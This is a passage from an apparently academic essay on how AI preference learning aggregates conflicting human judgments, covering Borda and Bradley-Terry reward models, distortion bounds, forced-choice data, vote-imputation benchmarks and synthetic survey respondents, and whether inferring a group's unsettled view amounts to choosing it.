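where both sums run over all the other options *c*, Pr is the chance from the formula, and *p* is the actual share of people who prefer *x* to *c*. In other words, the model has to get each option's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so they must also have higher actual ones. An option's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

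For Mackie's 100 voters, the best fit gives A a score of 0, C about 0.20 and B about 0.61. (Only the differences matter, so A's score can be set at 0.) B comes first, and the scores don't show that plurality would choose A or that instant runoff would choose C. The model's predictions for individual pairs are also slightly wrong. It predicts that 65 percent prefer B to A, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 55 percent prefer C to A, but the true figures are 60, 65 and 60.

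A better model could not recover the other rules' winners, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only scoring rule whose result can be worked out from pairwise shares alone. Suppose that in a different group of 100 voters, 20 rank the candidates A, B, C; 20 rank them A, C, B; 45 rank them B, C, A; and 15 rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise share is the same as in Mackie's example, so the two groups would produce identical reward models. But in the new group, plurality, instant runoff, pairwise majority and the Borda count all choose B. A developer who has only the pooled comparisons therefore cannot tell whether these rules agree or conflict.

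A cycle appears in the comparisons, but fitting the scores hides it. In the earlier example with blocs of 34, 33 and 33, majorities of about two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted scores are about 0.013 for A, 0 for B and −0.013 for C, so the model predicts a nearly even split on every pair. It would predict much the same if people were indifferent and tossed a coin each time. A developer could tell the two cases apart by checking the predictions against the choices. In the example, people chose the higher-scoring option in only 56 percent of comparisons, but they chose the majority's favourite in each pair in 67 percent.

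Saari would not mind the near-tie, since he thinks that ballots forming a cycle should cancel out. The Borda count is also attractive in practice for a chatbot because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. Both arguments for the rule are respectable, but a developer who thinks of training as measurement will not see a need to consider them.

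### Choosing the comparisons

Developers rarely compare every pair equally often, and the choice of pairs can change the ranking. Suppose annotators from the cyclic group compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A. The best fit puts A about 0.71 ahead of B, and B the same distance ahead of C. It predicts that 80 percent of people prefer A to C, when 66 percent prefer C to A. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the ranking becomes B, C, A. The developer may accidentally influence the result by choosing the pairs, just as a committee chair can influence it by setting the order of votes.

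Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. If C appears twice in the cyclic example, B comes first, because B now has two opponents that it usually beats. Duplicating B puts A first, and duplicating A puts C first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as near-duplicates.

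The way a developer prepares the data can also replace the Borda count with another rule. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues works well with three replies to one prompt: a bold one, a safe one and a dull one. Of 100 people, 60 value the bold reply at 10 and 40 value it at 0. Ten of those 40 value the safe reply at 1, and the other 90 people value it at 3. Everyone values the dull reply at 2.

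The bold reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value. But the safe reply beats the dull one by 90 to 10, which gives it 130 wins to the bold reply's 120, so the reward model ranks the safe reply first. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces Copeland's rule, which counts majority victories. The bold reply would then come first, even though the step looks like tidying the data.

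### Why more data and wider error bars do not help

A reward model's error bars show how much its scores might change if annotators made more comparisons. They fit what Levi called the black box reading, in which there is one correct value and our measurements of it are crude.

Suppose a large population is divided in the same proportions as the cyclic group. After roughly 60,000 comparisons of each pair, a developer could be about 95 percent confident that A's score is higher than B's, and even more confident that it is higher than C's. Two-thirds of the population would still prefer C to A. The extra data makes the developer more certain of the Borda ranking but gives no reason to think that this ranking is the group's preference.

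Error bars can also be wide when the group's view is settled. If only 12 residents have compared Sunday opening with Sunday closing, the bars will be wide even though the town has a clear majority. So their width doesn't reliably show whether a view is settled. Widening the bars would not fix this, because it would also make the town's view on the library look less settled.

The *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the fixed logistic curve with a more flexible one and can report a tie as undecidable when there are too few comparisons to rank a pair. That is useful for a view nobody has measured properly. But with enough data, there is no longer a reason to report such a tie, even if the voting rules still conflict.

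Siththaranjan and colleagues come closer to measuring what is needed. Their distributional reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores, which reflects differences between people or between the standards they apply. More data does not necessarily narrow the range. They tested the model on a dataset in which annotators judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They first relabelled half the data so that the prompt did not reveal which standard applied. By one measure, the replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model detected a conflict between standards that was not labelled in its training data.

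They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25 percent of the time. A distributional model that judged each reply by the low end of its range preferred the harmful reply 13 percent of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

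This is good evidence that a wide range can reveal conflicting standards, but conflict does not make a group's view indeterminate. The residents' split over Sunday opening should also produce a wide range, although the majority's preference is clear. The simpler of the two versions they tested, which gives each reply an average score and a spread, also cannot represent a cycle, because it always predicts that most people will choose the reply with the higher average.

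To detect indeterminacy, a developer would have to vary the aggregation rule instead of the sample, and see whether the winner changes.

### Making the rule explicit

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should make these choices openly, and that social choice theory can help them decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives a strong reason to agree: every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule, so developers who don't choose a rule still end up using one.

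Making the rule explicit does not show that it is the right one, but it does let other people object to it.

One way to compare rules is by how well they serve people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that standard training fits a single "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They study how badly real users could fare when developers train a model to please this imaginary one. They assume that each real user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply, and chooses between replies according to a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility that was possible.

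Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison, because the choices do not show how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, half the population values reply *b* at 3 points more than reply *a*, and the other half values it at 1 point less, so *b* is better on average. If the figures were instead 1 point more and 3 points less, *a* would be better. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

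The size of the loss depends on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. When β is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3 percent of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove a bound that makes the minimum distortion about 2.5 in this case. So for any method, some population would get at most about 40 percent of the average utility it could have had.

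For large β, the minimum distortion is close to β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, even when training can change the model freely. In practice, developers limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer chooses the two replies in each comparison in a correlated way. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has a distortion of about β/2 in all these cases. These figures are worst cases and do not measure how much real users lose.

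Distortion comes mostly from not knowing the group's view. If the best reply for a group is the one with the highest average utility, then each population in the example has a best reply, but the comparisons don't reveal it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator is enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that the time people take to answer also contains information about how strongly they feel. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons each user would have to make.

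But even if we knew everyone's utilities, we would still have to choose a rule for combining them. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, one reply is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, so the replies tie if we add utilities. If we multiply them instead, as economists who care about equality sometimes do, the first reply is better, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

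### Alternatives to a single score

Nash learning does not use scores. It trains the model to produce replies in a way that a majority would not, on average, reject in favour of any other way. With a short list of options and no limit on how far training can go, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so Mackie's voters would get B every time. In the cyclic example, it picks A and C 34 percent of the time each, and B 32 percent. The cycle therefore affects what the model does, but a user who sees one reply would not know that the model had, in effect, drawn lots.

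A developer can also keep several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, which four of them published in 2025, for fitting a small set of reward models that together reproduce the share of people who prefer each reply in a pair. Three reward models, weighted 34, 33 and 33, would reproduce the cycle exactly. Two different sets of models would fit Mackie's comparisons perfectly, one matching his voters and the other matching the 100 voters on whom the four rules agree. Keeping several models preserves the disagreement in the data, but it cannot recover rankings that the developer never collected.

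Other recent work gives language models a different aim when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three such aims. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whatever perspective the user requests. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as the population does.

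These aims suit different questions. A chatbot could fairly describe the cases for a park, housing and a market hall without deciding which the town prefers. Steering works well when each user can have a different answer, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few comparisons. Steering helps less with the mill, because the town has only one site. Matching the population's answers about the footbridge could mean reproducing hundreds of guesses.

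The review adds that anyone who calls a method pluralistic must say whose preferences define success. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still select one of several acceptable answers as the target.

Some economic models come closer to representing an unsettled preference. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), each person has a set of utility functions rather than one, and reserves judgment between two options whenever the functions conflict. This resembles the agreement test, and a reward model built this way could leave some pairs of replies unranked. But the paper presents a theory of preferences, not a training method, and a language model still has to respond to a prompt in some way.

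### What forced choices do to the data

Most preference learning methods start with comparisons in which annotators had to choose one option over another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment "flawed from the start" for this reason. If people cannot say that two options are incomparable, a rational person may look inconsistent, and the model will treat the inconsistency as noise.

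In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) had already tested how forcing people to choose affects their answers. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. In their first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

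| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who had the option to flip a coin used it about 30 percent of the time. Neither ignoring these coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient reproduces the votes of people who were forced to choose. The more popular patient got 83 percent of the forced votes, compared with 89 percent if we ignore the coin flips and 77 percent if we split them. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both corrections statistically, but each participant cast 15 votes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the totals suggest. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the forced votes that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient.

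So when people who would rather not choose are made to, they do not choose at random. They may follow a slight leaning or rely on whatever difference they see between the options, much as survey respondents relied on the names of imaginary laws.

A second study, by McElfresh and colleagues, looked for the reasons behind the coin flips by fitting several models to the answers of 106 people who had used the option at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal. For 22, it was a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving. For another 30, it was a general-purpose neural network, which doesn't explain why they flipped. These classifications are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but no single explanation covered everybody.

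Some people who choose to flip a coin are probably expressing a considered view. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. If 90 percent of forced choices favored the patient who drank less, a reward model would score that patient about 2.2 points higher on the Bradley-Terry scale, which is a large lead. Many of the people who made those choices may have believed that one drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney.

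## Can an AI system predict a group's view from partial evidence?

While a reward model learns from choices that people made, other AI systems supply answers that nobody gave. Consultation platforms use them to fill in votes that participants never cast, and research firms use them to answer whole surveys as imaginary people. A good prediction of residents' view on the library's opening hours could save the town a long count. But the same systems would also produce a figure for the footbridge, on which the residents may have no group view.

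### Filling in votes that nobody cast

Polis and Remesh are online platforms for large public consultations. Participants write short proposals and vote for or against one another's. Taiwan used Polis to help shape its rules for Uber, and the United Nations has used Remesh in peace-building. When there are thousands of proposals, each participant can read only a few. In one European consultation, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals, so on average each person voted on about 16 proposals, less than 0.4 percent of the total.

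A platform predicts missing votes because it needs a fuller record to sort participants into like-minded groups or summarise their views for officials. Researchers call this preference inference. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that proposal. This leaves every proposal's level of support unchanged, but it can make people who voted on few proposals look more alike than they are. Remesh combines a language model's representation of the proposals with patterns in how people voted. Both methods choose one of the possible ways to complete the record.

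*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this changes the picture of a group's opinions. Lequeu and colleagues collected four consultations from a third platform, Make.org, on German taxation, French healthcare, foreign digital interference and the future of Europe, in which nearly 90,000 people cast more than a million votes. They added ten existing datasets from Polis and Remesh. In each dataset, they trained models on 70 percent of the votes, tuned them on 15 percent and tested them on the remaining 15 percent.

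Researchers usually score such models by how many individual votes they get right. Lequeu and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on votes in favour and the success rate on votes against, so that a model can't score well by predicting that everybody agrees. They argue that this is not enough. Suppose one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while another group does the opposite. A model that predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about everyone, so it looks fair, but it has erased the disagreement. They therefore added three main measures of the whole picture:

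- *Approval.* After the model fills in the gaps, each proposal's overall approval should stay within the range that the actual votes make plausible. If 16 of 20 voters support a proposal, the 95 percent range runs from about 58 to 92 percent, so a completed record with 50 percent approval counts as a miss.
- *Group distortion.* For each proposal, this is the error in approval within the worst-predicted group, such as an age band or a political camp.
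- *Stability.* Clusters of people who voted alike before the model filled in the gaps should still be there afterwards.

| Method | How it predicts a vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network (SBGCL) | Learns from the network of people and proposals | Most accurate, but fifth on approval and stability and sixth on group distortion |
| Collaborative filtering | Uses people, or proposals, with similar voting records | Accurate and best on stability, but among the worst on most other measures |
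| Nearest neighbour | Copies the person's vote on the most similar proposal | Good on approval and group distortion, less accurate, worst on stability |
| Factorization machine | Learns a numerical profile of each person and proposal | Lowest group distortion |
| STUMP | Does the same, but starts from the proposal's text | Slightly less accurate than SBGCL, with much less distortion |

Accuracy accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in approval scores and 14 percent of the variation in stability. A faithful method should keep approval within the plausible range for roughly 95 percent of proposals, but no method exceeded 95 percent in any consultation. Even the factorization machine's approval estimates were off by an average of about 22 percentage points in the worst-predicted group.

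These scores may slightly exaggerate the damage. The plausible range assumes that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who did not. If supporters were quicker to vote, a correct prediction could fall outside the range. The 22-point figure comes from three consultations in which participants gave personal details. Two of them average less than one test vote per proposal, so some comparisons probably rest on a few people. Still, accuracy is only weakly related to the other measures, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Giving the models more votes per participant reduced group distortion but barely changed the scores for approval or stability, so Lequeu and colleagues suspect that some of the faults come from the methods rather than from the shortage of votes.

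### A true vote for every gap

Under the benchmark's definitions, every participant has a true vote on every proposal, +1 for support or −1 for opposition, so a missing vote is always an unknown vote. On this assumption, the European consultation would contain about 238 million true votes, of which the platform has recorded fewer than one million.

It is sometimes reasonable to assume that people have views on proposals they didn't vote on. Participants in the German tax debate voted on more than half of its 25 proposals, and they probably had views on many of the others. It is much harder to believe that each of 54,421 Europeans had a view on all 4,366 proposals about the continent's future.

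Lequeu and colleagues also dropped neutral votes to make the platforms comparable, because Remesh does not collect them. This removed some evidence of missing views before the test began. For example, 100 of the 1,000 participants in a consultation might see a proposal to sell the footbridge's name, with 12 supporting it, 18 opposing it and 70 voting neutral. Without the neutral votes, approval is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. The benchmark then treats those 70 votes as missing, so a model assigns a side to each of those 70 people and to the 900 who never saw the proposal. The completed record might show 400 people in favour and 600 against. The benchmark would count that 40 percent approval rate as exactly right, although only 30 people took a side.

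The accuracy test can't reveal this problem, because every test vote comes from someone who took a side. A benchmark could keep the neutral votes, where a platform collects them, and score how well models predict them. Some of these votes would come from people who had thought hard and were torn, and others from people with no view.

### Answers from people described in a prompt

Preference inference predicts people's votes from other votes they have cast, whereas a synthetic respondent need not be based on a real person. A researcher describes someone in a prompt, and a language model answers survey questions as if it were that person. If the description comes from data about a particular individual, people often call the result a digital twin.

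Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description, or persona, gave the participant's country, nine details such as age, education and health, and their answers about 21 personal values. One persona might be a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who says that caring for nature is "very much like me". Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 questions that the real participants had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

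The main measure is the share of variance in answers that the persona explains, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer. For each question, Suchecki and Florès fitted a statistical model that predicts the answer from the 31 facts, and tested it on people they had left out of the fitting. They did this separately for the human answers and for each language model's answers.

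A language model's answers can vary more or less than people's, so the researchers took the share of the model's variance that the persona explained and multiplied it by the ratio of the model's variance to the human variance. On whether children should learn obedience, Gemini's answers had 1.57 times the variance of people's, and the persona explained 78 percent of Gemini's variance. The product is 1.22, so the persona alone produced more variance in Gemini's answers than all causes combined produced in people's.

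| Average over 15 questions | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Total variance, relative to humans | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance the persona explains, in human units | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over, in human units | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

Real people who fit the same description disagree a great deal, and the models leave out most of that disagreement. This could lead a model to predict the wrong majority. Suppose 6,000 of the town's residents fit one description and 40 percent of them want the library open on Sundays, while 3,000 fit another and 90 percent of them do. Then 2,400 + 2,700 = 5,100 of the 9,000 residents are in favour. A model that gave everyone the most common answer for their description would predict 3,000 in favour and 6,000 against. The models in the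 study were less extreme, but the Pew Research Center also reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

Asking the model again does not restore the disagreement found among real people. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as the same persona, its answers showed only 12 percent of the variation in real people's answers that the persona did not explain.

The models were also poor at predicting individuals. Gemini's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the matched person's answers, and GPT-5-mini's had 0.26. The statistical model reached 0.44 from the same facts, but Suchecki and Florès had fitted it to other people's real answers, which a researcher hoping to avoid running a survey would not have.

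The averages were also unreliable, off by 0.44 of a human standard deviation for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. When asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's synthetic respondents were less trusting than the real ones, and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting. Someone with only the two sets of synthetic answers could not have known that the real respondents' level of trust lay between them.

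### What happened to "don't know"

Of the 210,000 answers the study sought from people, 2,366 (about 1 percent) were "don't know", a refusal or no answer. Suchecki and Florès counted these as missing. The models could not respond this way, because the prompt listed the substantive answers and told the model to select exactly one. So the study can't show whether either model would have said "don't know" if it could. The low human figure also doesn't show that the other 99 percent of answers reflected a view, since people often answer survey questions without having one.

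The synthetic respondents also reported more interest in politics than the real people did. About 20 percent of the real people said they were not at all interested, compared with 0.1 percent of the synthetic ones. If uninterested people are the most likely to have no view, a synthetic sample leaves out many of the people whose answers would show that a view was missing.

In a further experiment with 1,000 personas, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three facts that had mattered most to GPT-5-mini's answers on each question. The answers became less varied, with the most common answer's share rising from 45 to 55 percent on average. Nothing in the answers would have shown a user that information was missing, though the prompt did not allow the model to express doubt.

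The study doesn't show that people's views are indeterminate. The persona leaves 0.808 of the human variance unexplained, and some of that is probably random answering, but much of it may come from experiences that no list of 31 facts includes. A woman may firmly oppose opening the library on Sundays because her son works there, and nothing in her description would predict it. A group's view can also be clear when descriptions explain nothing. If 60 percent of every kind of resident want Sunday opening, there is a definite majority in favor, even though knowing someone's age or values doesn't help predict their answer.

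Predictable answers don't establish that a view exists. Knowing Americans' party affiliations would have helped to predict their answers about the Public Affairs Act, even though the act was imaginary.

Suchecki and Florès checked whether random answering could explain why people are less predictable than GPT-5-mini. For it to explain the whole difference, more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to a typical question would have to be noise, far more than researchers usually assume. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the check doesn't show which people had views and which were guessing.

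### The right totals from the wrong people

A synthetic sample could get the total right on every question and still misrepresent the group. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's complete sets of answers to 100 questions from two American surveys. For each real respondent, they compared the distance to the most similar synthetic respondent with the distance to the most similar other real respondent. If the synthetic respondents were like another sample of real people, the ratio of these distances would be about 1.

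Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on one survey, and the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer at random in the right proportions, without making a person's answers fit together, scored 1.16. The program had the advantage of using the real totals, but even after the researchers adjusted the models' totals to match, the models only slightly outperformed it.

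When a group chooses between packages of measures, a package can lose even when most people support each measure in it, as with the AI assistant's two safety measures. A synthetic sample that matches the group's support for each measure could easily miss this, because the result depends on which combinations each person wants.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four sets of experiments that the polling company Verasight has run with synthetic respondents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with synthetic respondents. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so he has the opposite interest, but his study also found that they are weak substitutes for individuals.

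In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered three questions in the role of 1,500 real respondents. Its answers came within about four points of their actual approval rating for President Trump. On an unfamiliar question about whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, it put the wrong side ahead, exaggerated the support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues built the strongest system they could. They took 1,000 real profiles from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions. Using probabilities avoided treating a 60 percent chance as a certainty. The error averaged 6.6 percentage points. It was 2.1 points on presidential approval and 1.8 on which party people would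 support for Congress, about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. It was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on a choice between federal budgets, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026.

The national totals were more accurate than the results for each party because some of the party errors cancelled out. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the system predicted that each party was more evenly split than it was. Increasing the number of synthetic people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since the extra people had the same flaws.

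Even an error of 11 or 12 points does not show whether the public had a view on a question. The question about Venezuela, which produced one of the largest errors, asked what people had heard, and most people know whether they have heard about something. The system missed the answer because the strike happened after GPT-5.4's training. By contrast, many people may never have weighed up the options in the budget question.

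The system's "don't know" answers are no better as evidence. In the prompt, the researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to give "don't know" a probability of 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent on little-known policies. Those ranges may be realistic, but a result showing that 25 percent of Americans had no opinion on a little-known policy would largely reflect the researchers' own estimate.

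### The best evidence for synthetic respondents

The most impressive results come from voting. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review still in draft, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of real Americans in studies of three presidential elections. Its answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with how those people voted. Presidential votes suit prediction because they depend heavily on stable party loyalties, and the voters had plainly made a choice.

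Synthetic respondents have also done well in market research. Suchecki and Florès describe work with Colgate-Palmolive in which a model generated synthetic respondents' comments on new personal-care products, and software converted the comments into ratings. Across 57 surveys, these ratings ranked the products about 90 percent as reliably as repeating the human surveys would have.

Better information about individuals may help. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, whose AI agents drew on people's own interviews or survey answers. The agents matched those people's answers 82 to 86 percent as consistently as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, an agent at 85 percent of that level would match 68 percent of her answers. This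 is a sensible way to judge a prediction, but it adjusts for questions that people answer inconsistently, and on those questions there may be no view to predict.

Other researchers have had less success with detailed information. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which digital twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.2 with the real person's, and were no more accurate than those of twins given only demographic details.

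Wang's study suggests that any prediction should beat a simpler method. An average of neighbouring countries' survey results, which requires no language model, was closer to a country's real results than two small language models were, and it ranked the countries about as well.

 

Ashokkumar and colleagues, whom Wang also cites, found that GPT-4 could predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers give some respondents different information or wording and compare the results. The ability to predict how answers change could be useful for finding questions on which the public has no settled view.

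### What a later count can check

A later count is a fair test of a prediction if it covers the same people and question, and if those people already held their views when the system made the prediction. The library question meets these conditions. If a system predicts that 58 percent of residents want Sunday opening and the clerk counts 57 percent, the system did well. The town should keep the prediction private until the count is over, because it could influence people's answers.

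A sample can be enough to check predictions, and asking everybody would make them unnecessary. A consultation platform could choose some of its missing votes at random, ask those participants to vote on the proposals with "neutral" as an option, and compare their answers with its predictions. This would test predictions of the votes that the platform needs to predict, whereas the benchmark tests predictions of votes that people had chosen to cast. Verasight's results show that success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another. Pollsters constantly ask about presidential approval, which makes predictions of it easy to check but a poor guide to how a system will do on a question nobody has asked before.

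A count could confirm all 9,000 rankings that a system predicted for the mill site, but not a further prediction that the town prefers the park, because the voting rules would still give different results from the same rankings.

The footbridge case is harder because residents may have had no view before they were asked. Suppose a system predicts 54 percent support for selling the name, and a survey that mentions the money for repairs finds the same. The system has correctly predicted how residents answer that question. But if most of them had no view until they read the question, the survey does not confirm that the town was in favour beforehand. A survey that didn't mention repairs might have found 47 percent support, and a system that predicted that result would have been just as successful.

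A developer could avoid this by predicting what residents would think after discussing the sale. Citizens' juries could test that prediction, as long as juries with different organisers and witnesses reached the same view.

The absence of a view can also be predicted. Morris and colleagues suggest that future systems could add a separate stage to predict non-attitudes. For the footbridge, a system might forecast how many residents will say they have never thought about the sale, how far support will fall if the question leaves out the repairs, and how many people will change their answers within a month. The town could check all three forecasts. If they were right, the council would have good reason to think that residents had no settled view, and knowing that would be more useful than a correct prediction of 54 percent.

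## Is inferring a view on an unsettled question the same as choosing the answer?

A system that can forecast that residents have no settled view on the footbridge can also be asked what the town wants, and it will produce an answer. If the town has no view, it is hard to see how that answer could be a finding about the town. A critic could argue that somebody must have chosen it:

1. No fact settles the group's view on the question.
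2. So even complete evidence about the group permits more than one answer.
3. Anyone who reports a single answer has to select it from those that the evidence permits.
4. The evidence does not make this selection, so the method does. The method includes the voting rule, the wording of the question, the model and the prompt.
5. So whoever decides on the method decides the answer.

The argument applies only to people who report a single answer. If a consultant tells the council that either the park or the market hall could fairly be called the town's preference, the consultant has not chosen between them.

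In the last step, "decides" means only that part of the answer comes from the clerk, whether or not she intends it to. Suppose she counts first places because her software does that by default, and announces that the town prefers the park. It would be unfair to accuse her of imposing her own taste, since she never set out to favour the park. But the residents' rankings didn't force that result, and a clerk who knew what each rule would produce could have picked the one that gave the result she wanted.

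### Changing the method and keeping the evidence

We can test whether inferring a view amounts to choosing it by holding the evidence fixed and changing the method. If the answer changes, the method helped to produce it. In Mackie's example of 100 voters, changing how much second place counted changed the winner. A council could test an AI system in the same way by giving it the same 500 comments from residents several times, varying the model and the wording of the prompt.

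An answer can vary from one system to another without anyone choosing it. Two systems might read the same 300 comments about the library and predict 45 percent and 58 percent support for Sunday opening. At least one of them is wrong. Unlike the rival results for the mill site, these predictions should converge as residents' actual answers come in.

An answer that stays the same across methods can also mislead. Three language models might all infer that the town favours selling the footbridge's name because all three were trained on cheerful news stories about sponsors. Their agreement would then reflect their shared training. The test therefore depends on using varied methods.

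### When the evidence rules out most answers

One reply is that the developer's choice is narrow. Suppose the evidence about a group rules out all but two of the 1,024 possible packages of ten rules for an AI assistant. Going from 1,024 to two takes nine halvings, and picking one of the last two takes one more. The group therefore supplied nine of the ten bits of information needed to pick a package, so it would be silly to call the whole package the developer's choice.

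This rightly corrects anyone who thinks that indeterminacy makes every inference arbitrary. But the last bit may be what people care about most. If the two remaining packages differ over whether the assistant reports users to the police, the developer settles that question by picking one, just as a manager who receives a shortlist of two from a hiring committee still decides who gets the job. The evidence does exclude the other 1,022 packages, and the developer can truthfully report that the group rejects them, as long as the report doesn't also attribute the final pick to the group.

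### When the group agreed to the method

Suppose that in January, before anyone has ranked the options, the residents vote to settle the mill question by a Borda count. In March, the count favours the market hall. The clerk has not chosen the answer, because she was not free to use another rule.

This shows that the person who infers the answer doesn't always choose it. The residents made the choice when they adopted the rule and applied it, and before that the town had no position for the clerk to discover. Similarly, two firms that appoint an arbitrator have to accept her award, but the award doesn't reveal what they had already agreed. Courts that fill gaps in statutes by a default rule are in a similar position, even if the legislature approved the rule.

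The reply also works only if the group has authorised a specific method. If the residents vote only to "use AI to find out what we think", the contractor still has to pick the model, word the question and decide how to treat people who have no opinion. Where these decisions change the answer, the contractor is choosing the answer, although with the residents' permission. Most chatbot users have not given even that much permission, since accepting a company's terms of service is not a vote for a particular way of combining views, such as the Borda count.

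### What the group would have said

A more ambitious reply is that the inference predicts what the group would say if someone asked it, or if its members thought the matter over. A prediction can be wrong, so the inference seems to be about a fact.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example that fits this reply. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. It is natural to say that Fred really wants box B, and a friend who hands it to him has not imposed a choice on him, because Fred's aim was already settled and he lacked only the knowledge of which box held the diamond.

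The footbridge case is different because the residents have no settled aim that the council could combine with the missing facts to infer their view. The council would have to claim something like "If the residents had discussed the sale, most of them would have supported it." Philosophers disagree about whether such conditionals are always either true or false.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both proposed that we evaluate a conditional of this kind by imagining a situation in which the if-clause is true but which otherwise differs as little as possible from reality. Stalnaker assumed that exactly one such situation is closest to reality. Either most residents support the sale in that situation or they don't, so one of the two conditionals must be true. Lewis objected that several situations can be equally close. The standard example involves the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi,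 who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither seems a smaller departure from reality. Lewis concluded that it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian.

Stalnaker answered that in such a case it is indeterminate which situation counts as closest. He could therefore accept that one of the two conditionals is true without accepting either one in particular. In the same way, a supervaluationist can say that a group has a favourite even though no option is determinately its favourite.

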